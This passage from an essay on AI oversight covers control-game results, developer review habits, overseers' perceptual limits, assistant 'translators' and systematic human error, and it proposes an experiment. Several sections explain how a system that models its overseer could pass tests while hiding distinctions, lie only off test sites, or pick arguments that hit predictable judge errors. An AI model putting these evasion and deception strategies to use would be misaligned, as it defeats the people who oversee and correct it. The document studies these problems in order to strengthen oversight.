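| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Attackers improve much faster than inspectors |
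| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve; escaping systems stay about the same |

These chances fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks by far the safest, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates also assume that the steps are independent and that the linear trends continue. Engels and colleagues did not vary how much the overseers could read, so we cannot tell from their results whether the losing overseers lacked information or failed to use it.

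### What software developers read and skip

Experiments give the judge a transcript, but people at work choose what to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did usually skimmed it. The developers put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

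Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer read and approved every line of serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again because the fix might have changed other parts of the code.

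One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code an agent had written. The files contained all the information needed, but the developer had not written them and understood them only superficially. Twelve of the 17 developers studied worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent's commands can delete data or expose passwords in ways that even a careful reading of the code would not reveal.

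In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. They may have used agents more, and so had more chances to hear of problems and to develop shortcuts. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour and did not count how many harmful actions they missed. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced users of Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Skipping approvals can therefore be part of a deliberate choice about where to pay attention.

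Overseers can also lose the ability to understand what they read. Mitchell and colleagues apply an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

### Reading speed and the bits in a theorem

Reading speed gives a rough estimate of how much information a person can take in. At 240 words a minute, and six characters a word including the space, a reader covers 24 characters a second. English is so predictable that most letters can be guessed from those before them. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each letter carries only about 1 bit of new information. By that measure, the reader takes in about 24 bits a second, compared with the 192 bits a second of the same text stored at 8 bits a character, as is common on computers.

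Reading the million bits that rule out a match among the flood schemes takes an hour and a half at 192 bits a second, but 12 hours at 24. The shorter estimate wrongly assumes that people can read arbitrary strings of characters as easily as ordinary prose.

Even the slower rate measures only how fast an overseer can read. An overseer who receives 1,000 proposals, each identified by a 20-bit number, could read the numbers in 14 minutes. If deciding whether each proposal is acceptable takes 10 minutes of thought, the whole task takes 167 hours. A judge could read the 43 bits that settle a debate over a trillion-gate circuit in two seconds, and anyone can check an AND gate. But if the disputed step is whether a soil test supports a claim about a dam, the judge might need a degree in engineering.

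Dividing a theorem's bits by a reading speed gives neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum for an overseer's time. The division leaves out time to think, and it treats every bit as something the overseer reads, although a lower bound may count bits that the overseer sends. The bound may also apply only to the worst case.

### Distinctions an overseer cannot perceive

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a limit that extra reading time cannot remove. Let *P*(*s*) be what an overseer perceives of an input *s*. The overseer's verdict depends on *s* only through *P*(*s*), so it has the form *g*(*P*(*s*)). Two inputs *s* and *t* look the same to the overseer when *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*). The overseer's perception therefore divides all possible inputs into groups whose members look the same, and every input in a group must get the same verdict.

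Suppose a flood wall is safe on clay and unsafe on silt, and the system sends the overseer a scan of the ground. An engineer could tell from the scan which one it is, but clay and silt look identical to the overseer, so whatever the overseer decides will be wrong for one of them. More scans would not help if the overseer could not see the difference in any of them.

However, a caption stating that the ground is silt would help, because the overseer can tell the words "silt" and "clay" apart. In Mahran's model, a scan with a caption is a different input from a scan alone. The argument therefore does not prove that sending more information is useless, but the extra information helps only if it creates a difference that the overseer can perceive.

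The same reasoning limits what an overseer can learn by testing a system. If the system cannot make a distinction that the overseer can, it must give the same answer in two cases where the overseer expects different ones, and thorough testing will expose this. But a system that makes more distinctions than its overseer, and can model how the overseer perceives things, can answer as though it made only the overseer's distinctions. Passing the test shows that the system can make at least those distinctions, but cannot rule out that it makes others. More intensive testing does not raise this limit, though a more perceptive overseer can.

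If overseers combine what they see, they can distinguish any two inputs that at least one of them can. Adding an overseer helps only if the new one notices a difference that all the others miss. Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges fit this pattern. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of one model, though the fall was not significant. The mixed panels also gave their members different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the different models.

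Overseers can also perceive a difference without understanding it. Someone who can copy two programs letter by letter can tell them apart without knowing which contains a mistake. Mahran therefore treats the ability to tell things apart as necessary but not sufficient for competence.

### Assistants as translators

If the overseer cannot read the scans, an assistant can translate them into words. This is a strong reply to the partition argument, because the overseer and the assistant together can make distinctions that the overseer alone cannot. Debaters already do some of this when they explain an unfamiliar subject to a judge.

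The overseer then has to trust that the assistant can tell clay from silt, that it reports what it sees, and that it knows the difference matters. If the assistant writes only "the ground is suitable", the overseer cannot tell whether it has failed at any of these. Developers who treat an agent's plan as a record of its actions are likewise relying on a translation written by the agent they are supervising.

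Comparing several sources can reduce this dependence. Mahran shows that when the overseer compares sources, a system that controls one of them, such as its own written reasoning, can hide a difference only if no source outside its control reveals it. For example, a soil sample from an independent laboratory could expose a false report about the scan, but a second copy of the assistant would add little if it had the same blind spot.

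An overseer can also test a translator on sites where engineers have already dug up the ground. These tests give useful evidence about honest mistakes but weaker evidence about dishonesty, because a translator that recognized the test sites could report truthfully on them and lie about others.

### Systematic human error

People may draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate translation, and they may make the same mistake every time. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem for debate as an oversight method. Human judges may be consistently wrong about certain topics, or there may be ways to manipulate them consistently.

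A small error rate can be serious if the system chooses which questions people answer. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of questions. If a false claim depends on one randomly chosen judgement, people will accept it 1% of the time. But if the system can choose among 300 ways to argue for the claim, each depending on a different judgement, there is about a 95% chance that people are wrong about at least one of those judgements. A system that can predict their mistakes can then get the claim accepted by choosing an argument that depends on one.

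Asking more people may not help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 questions, but if all five are wrong about the same questions, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

In a discussion of its agenda, the team suggests assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of the questions that a protocol might ask them. The protocol would then check whether wrong answers within that fraction could reverse the conclusion. If so, it would report uncertainty instead of a verdict. With at most one mistake allowed, the earlier conclusion drawn from 66 of 99 drug studies would stand, but the one drawn from 50 would not.

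This approach requires a limit on how many mistakes people make, though nobody has to know where those mistakes are. The limit may be hard to justify for questions where there is no better judge to compare people with. Like the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, the approach may also leave important questions unanswered.

### An experiment to separate the two shortages

Researchers could find out whether overseers lack information or understanding by varying each separately. They would ask ordinary programmers to review a set of programs, half of which contain a planted error, and to say which programs are faulty. Each programmer would work under one of four conditions:

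| | No lesson | General lesson on this kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary of the program** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Summary and the few decisive lines** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The researchers would prepare the lesson without looking at the programs, so it would contain no information about them. They would also show the corresponding lines from correct programs, so that the choice of lines did not reveal the answer. Specialists in this kind of error would receive exactly what Group 3 received.

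If Group 3 did much better than Group 1, overseers would mainly lack information, and better reports could fix that. If Group 3 did badly while Group 4 and the specialists did well, the decisive lines would contain enough information, but Group 3 would lack the understanding to use it. If the specialists also failed, the message would probably still leave out something important.

A fifth group would receive the whole program, including the decisive lines, but not the lesson. If this group did worse than Group 3, the extra text would be making the useful part harder to find, just as long critiques did for the judge in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests.

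Repeating the experiment with subtler errors would show how the shortage changes as the system's work gets harder. If a short lesson was still enough, training overseers could keep them useful. If the lesson eventually took years to learn, overseers would have to depend on translators, even if they had time to read the whole program.
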